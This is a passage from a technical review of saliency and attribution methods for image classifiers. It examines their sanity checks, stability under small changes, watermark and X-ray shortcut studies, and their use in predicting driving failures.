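They also studied DeconvNet, an older method that sets negative gradients to zero but ignores whether each filter was active. It produces noise in the simple random network. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small window, makes it behave like Guided Backpropagation, because the largest response usually comes from an active filter.

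The proofs are about random weights, and trained filters recover the image only partly. But the maps of trained networks showed the same insensitivity. When Nie and colleagues chose a different output of VGG16 to explain for a photograph of a tabby cat, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet barely changed, while the plain gradient map changed greatly.

As with these methods, part of the image remains in VisualBackProp's map when it averages over random filters. However, the method recovers only the overall size of the values in each patch and doesn't send gradients backwards, so Nie and colleagues' theorems don't cover it.

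### Class information that fades on the way back

Sixt and colleagues found a different cause of failure in methods that use the z⁺ rule. This rule passes relevance down from layer to layer as LRP does, but counts only positive contributions:

$$r_j = \sum_i \frac{(w_{ij}h_j)^+}{\sum_k (w_{ik}h_k)^+}\,R_i$$

Here R_i is the relevance of neuron i in the upper layer, h_j is the activation of neuron j in the lower one, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix gives the same result, up to scale, whatever vector it multiplies, so the map no longer depends on the class it started from.

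An example with two neurons per layer shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every layer passes 60% of the first neuron's relevance to the first neuron below and 40% to the second, and passes 30% of the second neuron's relevance to the first neuron below and 70% to the second.

| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) |
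| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) |

Each layer reduces the difference between the two maps to 30% of what it was, so after ten layers about six millionths of the original difference remains. Adding layers can't bring the difference back, because every neuron receives a weighted mixture of the relevance above it, with nothing subtracted.

Sixt and colleagues also found this in a trained VGG16, where the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical for the same photograph. The mixing is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones because each filter combines only nearby positions, but it was still considerable in ResNet50.

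Their results don't apply equally to all the methods they discuss:

| Methods | What Sixt and colleagues established |
|---|---|
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and LRP with the z⁺ rule | Their theorem predicts the loss of class information |
| LRP with the usual weighting of positive and negative parts (α = 2, β = 1) | Class information fades in experiments |
| PatternAttribution | Class information fades in experiments, with a partial theoretical explanation |
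| Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad | They fail in experiments, for a different reason |
| DeepLIFT | It keeps class information |
| Plain gradients, and LRP in its basic form | They don't converge in this way |

DeepLIFT, which sends back differences from a reference input, avoids this failure because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed too. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* later gave a broader theory that doesn't require non-negative matrices and so also covers Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad.

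The theorem doesn't cover the variant of basic LRP that Bojarski and colleagues compared with VisualBackProp, so the close match between the two sets of maps remains unexplained.

VisualBackProp can also be written as a chain of non-negative matrices, since it enlarges a map with weights of 1 and multiplies it by averaged activations. But two deep cells on opposite sides of the picture spread to separate sets of pixels, so their columns are orthogonal, a case the theorem excludes. The deep layers therefore still influence which broad part of the picture is highlighted. The chain also starts at the last convolutional layer, so it carries no class information that could be lost.

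### Methods that explain different depths

Grad-CAM passed the weight test, but its task is easier than that of most methods because it sends gradients back only to the last convolutional layer. A method that continues to the pixels goes through many more layers, where it can lose information about the class or pick up edges. Khorram and colleagues think the shorter path partly explains why Grad-CAM's maps agree fairly well with the classifier.

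Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that researchers usually apply different methods at different layers, which skews the comparison. They evaluate all methods at the same layers instead.

I-GOS and VisualBackProp differ even more, because I-GOS explains the whole computation from pixels to output, while VisualBackProp explains only the part up to the last convolutional layer. To compare them fairly, one could give I-GOS a score from that layer, such as its total activation, and search for the smallest region whose removal lowers it. If the two maps then agreed, VisualBackProp would be a fast substitute for I-GOS in explaining the convolutional layers. A comparison using the class score could not separate errors in VisualBackProp's map from the effect of leaving out the output layers.

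### The watermark experiment

Random weights are an extreme case, because there is little reason to explain an untrained network. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) instead compared networks that had all learned to classify but had learned different things about a watermark.

The researchers made three versions of a dataset from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, a translucent logo with text, so the watermark was a useful clue to the class. In the balanced version, half of each class had it, so it gave no information about the class. The third version had no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

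The confounded networks relied on the watermark. They scored 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The score is the probability that a network ranks a random picture of one class above a random picture of the other, so guessing would give 0.5.

Clark and colleagues then ran five attribution methods on every test image with and without the watermark. They divided the average attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, for all five methods and all three types of training.

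The table shows how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explains, for the confounded and balanced networks only. The last two rows are controls that don't use a network.

| Method | Is there a watermark in the test image? | Was the watermark informative in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution (DeconvNet) | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
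| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |
| Edge detector | 39% | 0% |
| Raw pixel values | 51% | 0% |

A developer who saw the watermark highlighted would probably conclude that the network was using it as a shortcut. These results show that it would be highlighted almost as strongly if it were useless to the network. Clark and colleagues conclude that visually salient features receive attribution whether or not they are informative for the task.

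They also reversed the colour encoding, so 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The networks classified about as well as before, but the watermark now lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and for integrated gradients in the confounded and balanced networks. This makes sense for methods that multiply by the input, because bright pixels now had values close to zero. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more attribution than the rest of the image, which suggests these two methods respond more to edges.

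Clark and colleagues apply a stricter standard than faithfulness. They ask whether the watermark was informative about the class, while a faithful map should mark anything that changes the output. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 on the confounded ones, so the unfamiliar watermark did affect their predictions, and a map that highlighted it may have been right.

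The maps are harder to justify for the balanced networks. These networks scored 0.89 on all three test sets, so the watermark seems to have had little effect on them, yet it still received about twice the average attribution. Clark and colleagues note that a network may use a watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath. If so, the watermark should receive some attribution even though it isn't a shortcut.

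The measure may also hide some differences between networks, because it takes the absolute value of each score. In Adebayo and colleagues' weight test, the signs of integrated gradients changed much more than their sizes. The study also used only one type of convolutional network and the default settings of each method.

I-GOS, iGOS++ and VisualBackProp were not among the five methods. I-GOS should do better in principle, because removing a watermark that doesn't affect the score would only add to the area penalty. VisualBackProp seems more vulnerable, since a watermark has strong edges and the method doesn't measure whether they affect the output. Both predictions would be easy to test on Clark and colleagues' data.

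### Objections to the randomisation tests

Binder and colleagues argue that the weight test can reward bad maps. Many researchers measure the similarity of two maps with the structural similarity index, which compares small patches and equals 1 for identical images. If two maps A and B are uncorrelated noise, the expected index is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where σ² is the variance within a patch and C₂ is a small constant. With variances of 0.04 and C₂ = 0.0009, this is 0.011, which counts as an almost perfect pass. A method that draws random dots would therefore do very well. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, so part of their good result may come from the noise.

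They also argue that a good map should sometimes change little after randomisation. If the early layers don't respond to a feature, the later layers can't either, so a faithful map should give that feature a low score both before and after the later layers are randomised. They kept a trained VGG16 intact up to layer 12 and randomised the rest. In the LRP maps, a lake surface and a patch of grass stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stayed visible.

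The choice of images matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats the task as a confounding factor in the weight test. If every picture shows one object on an empty background, the maps of a trained and a random network may both mark the object because there is nothing else to mark. On several specially designed tasks, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients did equally well in a modified version of the test. This shows that a method can fail because of the task, but it doesn't remove all doubt about Guided Backpropagation, whose maps for the tabby cat hardly changed with the class.

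Binder and colleagues also covered parts of images with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the prediction. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on this test. They take this as a sign that the weight test is incomplete. The result may equally reflect a weakness in the covering test, since a smooth map that follows objects can score well without depending on the class.

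Binder and colleagues are right that the weight test shouldn't be used to rank methods, because a larger change in the map doesn't mean a better explanation. Their defence of maps that change little under randomisation applies only partly to VisualBackProp. The early layers still limit what the network can respond to, so the defence can justify a map that keeps its general shape when the later layers become random, but not one that stays exactly the same when the steering angle changes completely, if a developer wants to know what determined the angle. An objection similar to the one about noise applies to iGOS++, because a blank map also gets credit for being different from the original.

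## How stable are the maps, and is one map enough?

A map should change when the network's weights are randomized, but stay much the same when nothing relevant has changed. Even for a single trained network, a tiny change to the image or a change to the method's settings can alter the map. The map can also vary because several regions could each explain the prediction, and the method selects one of them.

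### Tiny changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for tiny changes to a photograph that alter the map but not the prediction. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, got right. They could move the highlighted area to another part of the picture without changing any pixel by more than 8 brightness levels. In one example, the highlighted area moved from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still predicted "trailer truck".

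Even when the researchers raised or lowered every pixel by 8 levels at random, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This is a smaller change than it seems, because 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of the image and neighbouring pixels can easily swap ranks. The maps kept their overall shape under the random changes but not under the deliberate ones. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

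Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that they could make a map look like almost any target they chose. They altered an image x into x′ by minimising

$$\lVert h(x') - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2$$

where h is the map, hᵗ is the target map and g is the network's output. With VGG16, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. They succeeded with six methods, including integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule, using 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the output typically moved by only about 0.001.

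A function with two inputs shows how this is possible. A network can compute the larger of two numbers with a single ReLU, as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the input (1.01, 1), the output is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0). For (1, 1.01), the output is the same, but the gradient is (0, 1). Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) also jump, from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01).

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that such jumps don't mean the method is broken, because the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both points, and the sensitivity itself has changed. That is true in this example, but either map alone would suggest that the input it doesn't highlight hardly matters, even though that input would keep the output at 1 if the highlighted one disappeared.

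Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to the sharp bends that ReLUs create in the network's function. Their remedy is to compute the map with a smooth replacement for the ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big)$$

A smaller β gives a smoother curve, and the proven limit on how far the gradient map can change shrinks in proportion to β. In the two-input example with β = 1, the gradient moves only from (0.502, 0.498) to (0.498, 0.502). In experiments, lowering β brought back the original maps, and the smoothed maps were also harder to attack directly. The drawback is that a smoothed map describes a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction.

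Later work has looked at both the network and the method. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) finds that networks that resist adversarial changes to their predictions also have more interpretable maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows for a one-layer model that the stability of gradients and integrated gradients depends on two properties of the network, the curvature of its activation function and the size of its weights. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) changes the method instead. Under attacks on the maps of ImageNet classifiers, its version of integrated gradients was on average about 90 times as stable as the next-best method. But stability alone isn't enough, since a method that returned the same picture for every photograph would be perfectly stable.

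Neither Ghorbani's team nor Dombrowski's tested I-GOS or VisualBackProp. There is some reason to expect both to be steadier than gradients. In the two-input example, removing only the larger input lowers the output from 1.01 to 1, so I-GOS would have to remove both inputs to lower it further, whichever is larger. VisualBackProp multiplies activations, which change gradually as the image changes, whereas gradients can jump. Small changes can still grow from layer to layer, so only an experiment could show how stable either method is.

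The adversarial photographs that Qi and colleagues used with I-GOS don't show how stable the maps are. The maps changed completely, but so did the prediction, so a good map should have changed too. Qi and colleagues show only individual examples, and they warn that someone could design an attack aimed at the highlighted regions.

### A shift that changes nothing

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared maps from two networks that behave identically. They trained the first on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. To make the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit, so any difference between their maps comes from the method.

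Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 and no bias, so an input of 0.5 gives an output of 1. If the input is shifted down by 1, to −0.5, the neuron needs a bias of 2 to give the same output. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but the gradient multiplied by the input changes from 1 to −1.

| Method | Same map after the shift? |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet | Yes |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | No |
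| Integrated gradients, darkest pixel value as baseline | Yes |
| Integrated gradients, zero as baseline | No |
| LRP | No |
| PatternAttribution | Yes |

The darkest value works as a baseline because it shifts along with the image. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern instead of a uniform shift, integrated gradients failed with both baselines, and the pattern appeared in the heatmap. Passing this test doesn't prove that a method is good, since Guided Backpropagation passes even though its maps barely changed when the network's weights were randomized.

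I-GOS with a blurred baseline should pass the test when the shift is uniform. Blurring the shifted image gives the original blur plus the same shift, so every masked image shifts by the same amount and the new biases cancel it. This doesn't hold for a checkered pattern, because blurring alters the pattern. VisualBackProp should pass both versions of the test as long as the program doesn't multiply the map by the pixel values, since the two networks have identical feature maps from the first layer on.

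### Noise tests on driving networks

Researchers at the Vienna University of Technology use VisualBackProp to compare the stability of driving networks. Each network has a convolutional part that processes the camera image and a recurrent part that remembers earlier frames and steers. The researchers compute one map for a clean image and another after adding random noise to it, then compare the two with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical maps. A high value is supposed to mean that the network's attention is robust.

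Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*, compared five networks in a driving simulator, using noise with a variance of 0.1 and 0.2. The maps changed least for a sparsely connected network of 19 neurons, but this network was not the safest in summer. At the higher noise level, it left the road in 11% of summer runs and 1% of winter runs, compared with 5% and 3% for a sparse network of 64 neurons of another type.

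Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, repeated the comparison with nine types of recurrent network, using the same noise levels and 1,600 pairs of maps per season. Two variants of their own design had the most stable maps. All nine networks had convolutional parts with the same structure, but the recurrent part affects what the convolutional part learns during training. The maps can reveal these differences in learning, but not how the recurrent part itself responds to noise, because VisualBackProp doesn't use that part.

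*Depth Matters* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2025) tested four networks on a real car, one tenth of full size. Each network had completed five laps using colour and depth images, but three crashed when noise was added at a level of 0.1. The fourth kept driving even at 0.3. Its maps were 86% similar to its noise-free maps at a noise level of 0.1, 75% at 0.2 and 67% at 0.3. The maps of the other three changed much more at 0.1.

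Clement and colleagues suggest that this stability may be a key reason why the fourth network kept driving. Only one of the four networks did so, so the evidence for a link is thin. The amount of noise is also unclear, because they call these levels a variance but write them with σ, the usual symbol for a standard deviation. A variance of 0.1 means a standard deviation of about 0.32, about three times as much noise as a standard deviation of 0.1.

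A map may be stable because of the network, the method or both. The network may have learned filters that respond little to noise. VisualBackProp also averages many feature maps, which cancels some of the noise in each, and its deepest maps are too coarse to show fine disturbances.

The similarity index can add to the effect, because it treats two completely black patches as identical. If 70% of the picture is black in both maps and the highlighted parts have nothing in common, the average similarity would still be about 70%, higher than the 67% in the car experiment. Networks with small highlighted areas therefore have an advantage. Farsang and colleagues observed that their sparse networks, including the one with the most stable maps, highlighted fewer irrelevant areas than the fully connected ones.

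Running the same comparison on an untrained network and using a second attribution method on the trained one would help to separate these causes. If the untrained network's maps were just as stable, the stability would be weak evidence about what the trained network had learned. None of the three studies reports either control.

### Changing the settings of I-GOS

I-GOS requires the user to choose a mask resolution, two penalty weights and a baseline image. Qi and colleagues tried three pairs of penalty weights on VGG19 with 28 by 28 masks:

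| Area weight λ₁ | Smoothness weight λ₂ | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0825 | 0.5418 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0861 | 0.5624 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0899 | 0.5701 |

Increasing both weights a hundredfold made little difference to the average scores. The individual masks may have changed much more, because the scores depend only on the order of the pixels, not on the size of the highlighted region. Suppose removing three equal regions would lower the class score by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05. The search removes all three if the area penalty is 0.01 per region, two if it is 0.1, and only one if it is 0.5. A user would see three different masks, all consistent with the same ranking.

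Changing only the mask resolution also moved the highest-ranked pixel onto or off the object in some images. In the pointing game, which checks whether this pixel falls on the object, 14 by 14 masks scored about 2.5 percentage points lower than 28 by 28 masks on MS COCO but 2.2 points higher on PASCAL VOC.

In their tables, Qi and colleagues don't compare their heavily blurred baseline with other baselines. The choice of baseline should matter a good deal, because a weak blur leaves broad patches of colour in place. If the network relies on those colours, no mask can remove them, so the search is limited to finer details.

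Two runs of I-GOS with the same settings can differ because the method adds random noise. The small standard deviations for iGOS++ don't rule this out, because the average score over thousands of images can stay steady while individual masks vary. Comparing the masks from several runs on the same image would measure this variation directly.

### Several regions that are each enough

Maps can also differ because a network has more than one way to recognise an object. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, also from the Oregon State group, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) set out to count these ways. The group had seen hints of them in pictures such as the school bus mentioned earlier.

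They divided each image into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and looked for minimal sufficient explanations. These are sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence when everything else is hidden, and that fall below 90% if any patch is taken away. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers used beam search, which follows a fixed number of candidates at once:

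1. Compute an ordinary heatmap and take its 15 highest-scoring patches as 15 separate starting regions.
2. Extend each region in 15 ways, each time by adding one of the highest-scoring patches that it doesn't yet contain.
3. Run the network on all 225 extended regions and keep the 15 with the highest confidence.
4. Repeat until the regions reach the 90% threshold.

For about 80% of ImageNet images, VGGNet needed at most 10 of the 49 patches, or 20% of the picture. Up to 10 of the highest-ranked patches from a Grad-CAM or I-GOS map were enough for only about 50% of images. This comparison puts I-GOS at a disadvantage because it doesn't look for sufficient regions.

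The search found two to four entirely separate regions in 18% of the images. When Shitole and colleagues allowed two regions to share one patch, it found two to five regions in 31%. They also report averages of about 2 and 5 regions per image, but these are too high to match the percentages. A search with 15 candidates returns at most 15 regions, so with those percentages the averages could be at most about 1.6 and 3. The percentages are probably more reliable, because the group's retrospective, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, also reports several explanations for about 30% of images.

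The count depends on the search and on how the hidden patches are filled, as well as on the network. The share of images with separate regions was 18% with 15 candidates and 13% with 3, so even the wider search may have missed some. The main experiments filled the hidden patches with black. With a blurred filling, which avoids sharp borders, small regions were enough for more images.

### Structured attention graphs

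Shitole and colleagues show several explanations together in a structured attention graph. The top row has up to three sufficient regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each region branches down into versions with one patch removed, then versions with two removed, and so on, each labelled with the network's confidence. The graph stops wherever the confidence falls below 40%.

For example, VGGNet classified a photograph of a seashore as a shopping cart because of a fence. The graph shows that the fence alone gave a confidence of 52%, and the fence and its reflection together gave more than 83%. The reflection was not enough on its own. A heatmap could highlight both regions but would not show how they combine to affect the confidence.

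The researchers tested the graphs on 60 engineering students, who saw two partly hidden versions of a photograph and had to say which one the network would classify more confidently. Each student answered ten such questions with one type of explanation. Those with graphs got 8.6 right on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS and 5.3 for Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5. Students with graphs were also less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while students with either heatmap were about equally confident in both.

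The task suited the graphs because they directly show what happens when parts of the image are missing. According to the retrospective, the test also used images with several explanations, which are a minority of ImageNet. The result is good evidence that one heatmap isn't enough for such images, but it doesn't show how much the graphs would help with other images.

The graphs take more effort to read. Accuracy was only 66% with an earlier version, and participants spent much of their time matching the hidden pictures to the nodes of the graph. Highlighting the related nodes raised accuracy to 86% and cut the time by 30%. The graphs also take longer to compute, at 38 seconds per image with 15 candidates, compared with about 5 seconds for I-GOS on the same graphics card.

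### What a single mask leaves out

Suppose a network recognises a goldfinch from its head and wing together, or from its tail and feet together. A method that looks for the smallest region that preserves the prediction has two equally good answers. I-GOS looks for a small region whose removal destroys the prediction, so it must remove one part from each pair. It has four equally good answers: head and tail, head and feet, wing and tail, or wing and feet. iGOS++ requires a region that both preserves the prediction when kept and destroys it when removed. Any three of the four parts meet this requirement, so it also has four answers.

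Each of these methods returns only one map. A user who saw the head and tail highlighted might conclude that the network combines them, although in this example the two together are not enough for the network to classify the image as a goldfinch. VisualBackProp would probably highlight all four parts if they activate the deep layers, but its map wouldn't show which parts belong together or that either pair is enough.

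When several masks are about equally good, a little noise or a slightly different penalty can change which one the search returns, so two I-GOS masks for the same image may have little in common even though both are correct. A user can check whether they are by running the search several times with different noise or starting masks, then removing each highlighted region from the original image. If every removal destroys the prediction, the masks probably show different combinations of image parts that the network depends on. A search has failed if the prediction survives the removal of the region it highlighted.

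## Do the maps help people predict or correct a network?

The best evidence that these maps can help someone correct a network comes from a study of chest X-rays. Khorram and colleagues used iGOS++ to find a fault in a COVID-19 classifier, then removed its cause and retrained the classifier.

### A printed letter on an X-ray

The classifier sorted X-rays into normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. Its data came from COVIDx, a public collection with 13,786 training images and 1,572 validation images. The iGOS++ map sometimes highlighted a letter "R" printed on the X-ray. Radiographers add this letter to mark the patient's right side, so it has nothing to do with the disease. It could still help a classifier if, for example, the COVID-19 images came from hospitals that print the letter differently.

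The masks had 32 by 32 cells, enough to pick out a single letter. Grad-CAM's maps for the same network had only 8 by 8 cells and didn't reveal the problem.

A highlighted letter is weak evidence by itself that the network used it. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, attribution methods highlighted a watermark almost as strongly when it was useless to the network as when it was useful. The X-ray case is convincing because Khorram and colleagues treated the map as a hypothesis and changed the images to test it.

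When the 6% of pixels that ranked highest, which were mostly the letter, were restored to a heavily blurred X-ray, the classifier predicted COVID-19 with 43% confidence, which can be the highest of three classes. Blurring a small share of the highest-ranked pixels in the original image, such as 12%, changed the prediction. However, iGOS++ searches for regions that have these two effects, so the results are a less independent check on its maps than they seem.

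In another test, the researchers didn't use the map. They located the printed text with CRAFT, a program that detects characters in images. They then blurred a few X-rays of COVID-19 and pneumonia patients until the classifier classified them all as normal. When they restored only the text, it classified them all as COVID-19, including those of the pneumonia patients. Restoring a rectangle without text as a control would have made the test stronger, because a blurred X-ray with one sharp rectangle is unlike the training images.

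Finally, Khorram and colleagues removed the text from all the training and validation images, filled the gaps using the surrounding pixels, and retrained the classifier.

| Measure | With text | Without text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.19% | 95.93% |
| Precision | 95.75% | 95.70% |
| Recall | 91.85% | 94.49% |
| F1 score | 93.81% | 95.08% |

Recall is the share of actual cases that the classifier finds, precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and the F1 score combines the two. Recall improved by 2.6 percentage points with almost no loss of precision. The gain in accuracy was small, with about 12 more of the 1,572 images classified correctly.

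Khorram and colleagues give one result for each dataset, the best F1 score on the validation images. Networks trained twice on the same data usually differ a little, so without repeated runs we can't tell how much of the gain is due to chance. The validation images also differed slightly between the two classifiers, because one set had text and the other didn't. X-rays from a hospital outside the collection would be a better test, since any link between the letter and the disease would probably not hold there.

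The evidence that text could trigger a COVID-19 prediction is therefore stronger than the evidence that removing it made the classifier better.

### Predicting steering errors

For a self-driving car, it would be more useful to detect a mistake before it causes an accident. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried this with VisualBackProp. They trained PilotNet on 54,000 camera images, then trained a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error from the VisualBackProp map. For comparison, they trained the same kind of predictor on the camera images. They counted any steering error above five degrees as a failure.

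| Steering angle | Failures detected from maps | Failures detected from images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps were much better than the images for predicting failures at small steering angles, but no better in the sharpest turns. The result is hard to use because Mohseni and colleagues don't report false alarms. The higher detection rates could partly come from more frequent warnings, since a predictor that raised the alarm for every image would detect every failure.

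The map contains no information beyond what is in the image and the convolutional layers, but it could still work better than the image because it leaves out much of the scenery, which could make the error easier to learn from a small dataset. The map also leaves out the fully connected layers, a limitation that *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) mentions, so it may look normal even when an error arises in those layers.

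Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, used VisualBackProp for an easier task, recognising images unlike the training data. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on the maps for Udacity's road images. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar maps better than unfamiliar ones. On 500 new Udacity images, the average structural similarity between a map and its reconstruction was about 0.7. On 500 images from a model car on an indoor track, it was almost 0, and the method flagged all 500 as novel.

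Telling a public road from an indoor track is fairly easy. When the researchers added noise to the Udacity images, the two groups were closer together, because the lane markings were still visible in the maps. They also point out that novelty isn't the same as error, since a network may steer correctly on an unfamiliar road and make mistakes on a familiar one.

Their paper also includes a small version of the label test, which is otherwise missing for VisualBackProp. They trained one network on real steering angles and another on random angles, then compared the two networks' maps for the same image. Only the map from the network trained on real angles highlighted the edge of the road. This was a single image compared by eye, but it suggests that the maps depend on what the network learned.

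### Maps against other warning systems

In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) tested a warning system in a driving simulator, where they could let the car leave the road. They used SmoothGrad rather than VisualBackProp. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. The warning system reduces each map to one number and raises an alarm when that number is unusually high compared with normal driving in sunny weather. The 349 failures in the test came from bad weather, poor light and networks with deliberately introduced faults.

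In its best setting, ThirdEye predicted 99% of the failures up to three seconds ahead, with a precision of 44%. SelfOracle, an earlier system that looks for unusual camera images, predicted 86% with a precision of 31%.

This is a good result for the warning system, but it doesn't show that the maps highlighted the right places. The best setting used the average change in pixel scores from one map to the next:

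$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_t(i) - h_{t-1}(i)\big) = \bar h_t - \bar h_{t-1}$$

Here h_t(i) is the score of pixel i at time t, N is the number of scores and the bar means an average. The formula reduces to the change in the map's average brightness, so moving every highlight from the road to the sky would leave it unchanged. Another setting, which used an autoencoder and so could respond to where the highlights were, did about equally well.

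*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) then compared ThirdEye with two methods that don't use maps. The main one is an ensemble, a group of networks with the same design but different random starting points. The system raises an alarm if their steering angles disagree. The other method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. The table shows results for 265 failures, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

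| Warning system | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% |

Even five networks gave far fewer false alarms than ThirdEye and missed fewer failures. They took only 2.5 milliseconds per image, while ThirdEye was by far the slowest system compared. The figures depend on the test. Although Stocco co-wrote both papers, ThirdEye's precision fell from 44% to 24% between them, after the researchers changed how they divided the recordings into time windows. Grewal and colleagues also chose the best alarm threshold for each system after seeing the results. Failures are much rarer in ordinary driving than in these simulations, so every system would have lower precision on the road.

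This comparison did not include VisualBackProp, which is much faster than SmoothGrad. Anyone who wants to use VisualBackProp for warnings should compare it with a small ensemble, because beating the raw camera image is a much lower standard.

### What people get from a map

A developer looking for a fault has to interpret the map, whereas a warning system needs only a number. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal false cues that the user doesn't suspect. They planted artificial cues in training images and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them, so they knew what a good explanation should reveal.

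The explanations tested, which included attribution maps, were ineffective when the user didn't know which cue to look for. They were especially poor for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could also suggest that a network relied on a planted cue when it didn't.

The letter on the X-rays was an unusually easy cue to find because it is small, has a definite location, and obviously isn't part of the lungs. If the COVID-19 images had instead been slightly blurrier than the others, a map might have highlighted the lungs, and a developer would have had no reason to be suspicious.

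*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which people guessed a person's age from a photograph, with or without help from a network that predicted the age. Seeing the network's prediction made their guesses more accurate. Adding a saliency map had no significant effect on their accuracy or their trust in the network, whether the map explained a good network, explained a bad one, or was random and unrelated to the photograph.

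A highlight around the eyes gives no hint whether to guess higher or lower, so it makes sense that the maps didn't improve the guesses. The result on trust is more worrying, because a random map should have made people more cautious if they could recognise a bad explanation. The trial did not test whether people could predict what the network would do with a new image. Shitole and colleagues' test with engineering students came closer to testing this, and students with I-GOS maps did little better than guessing.

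Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed people Grad-CAM maps drawn as solid masks, contour lines or coloured heatmaps, and asked whether each map matched an object in the picture. The drawing style had a significant effect on the answers. People were also more willing to accept a map that covered too much than one that covered too little, and more likely to accept maps whose values were close to the minimum or maximum.

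The last finding could favour I-GOS over a method with more gradual scores, even if both are equally faithful, because I-GOS masks can have many values near 0 or 1. Zhao and colleagues also describe how a good match can mislead people, who may see a map covering a beagle and assume that the network predicted "beagle" when it predicted "grass". Their study measured only whether people thought the map matched the object, not how often they make this mistake.

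### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Better drawing or training wouldn't remove every difficulty, because some maps don't contain the information a user wants. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) for a large group of methods, those that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a network's output is the sum of two functions, the network's scores are the sums of the two functions' scores. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

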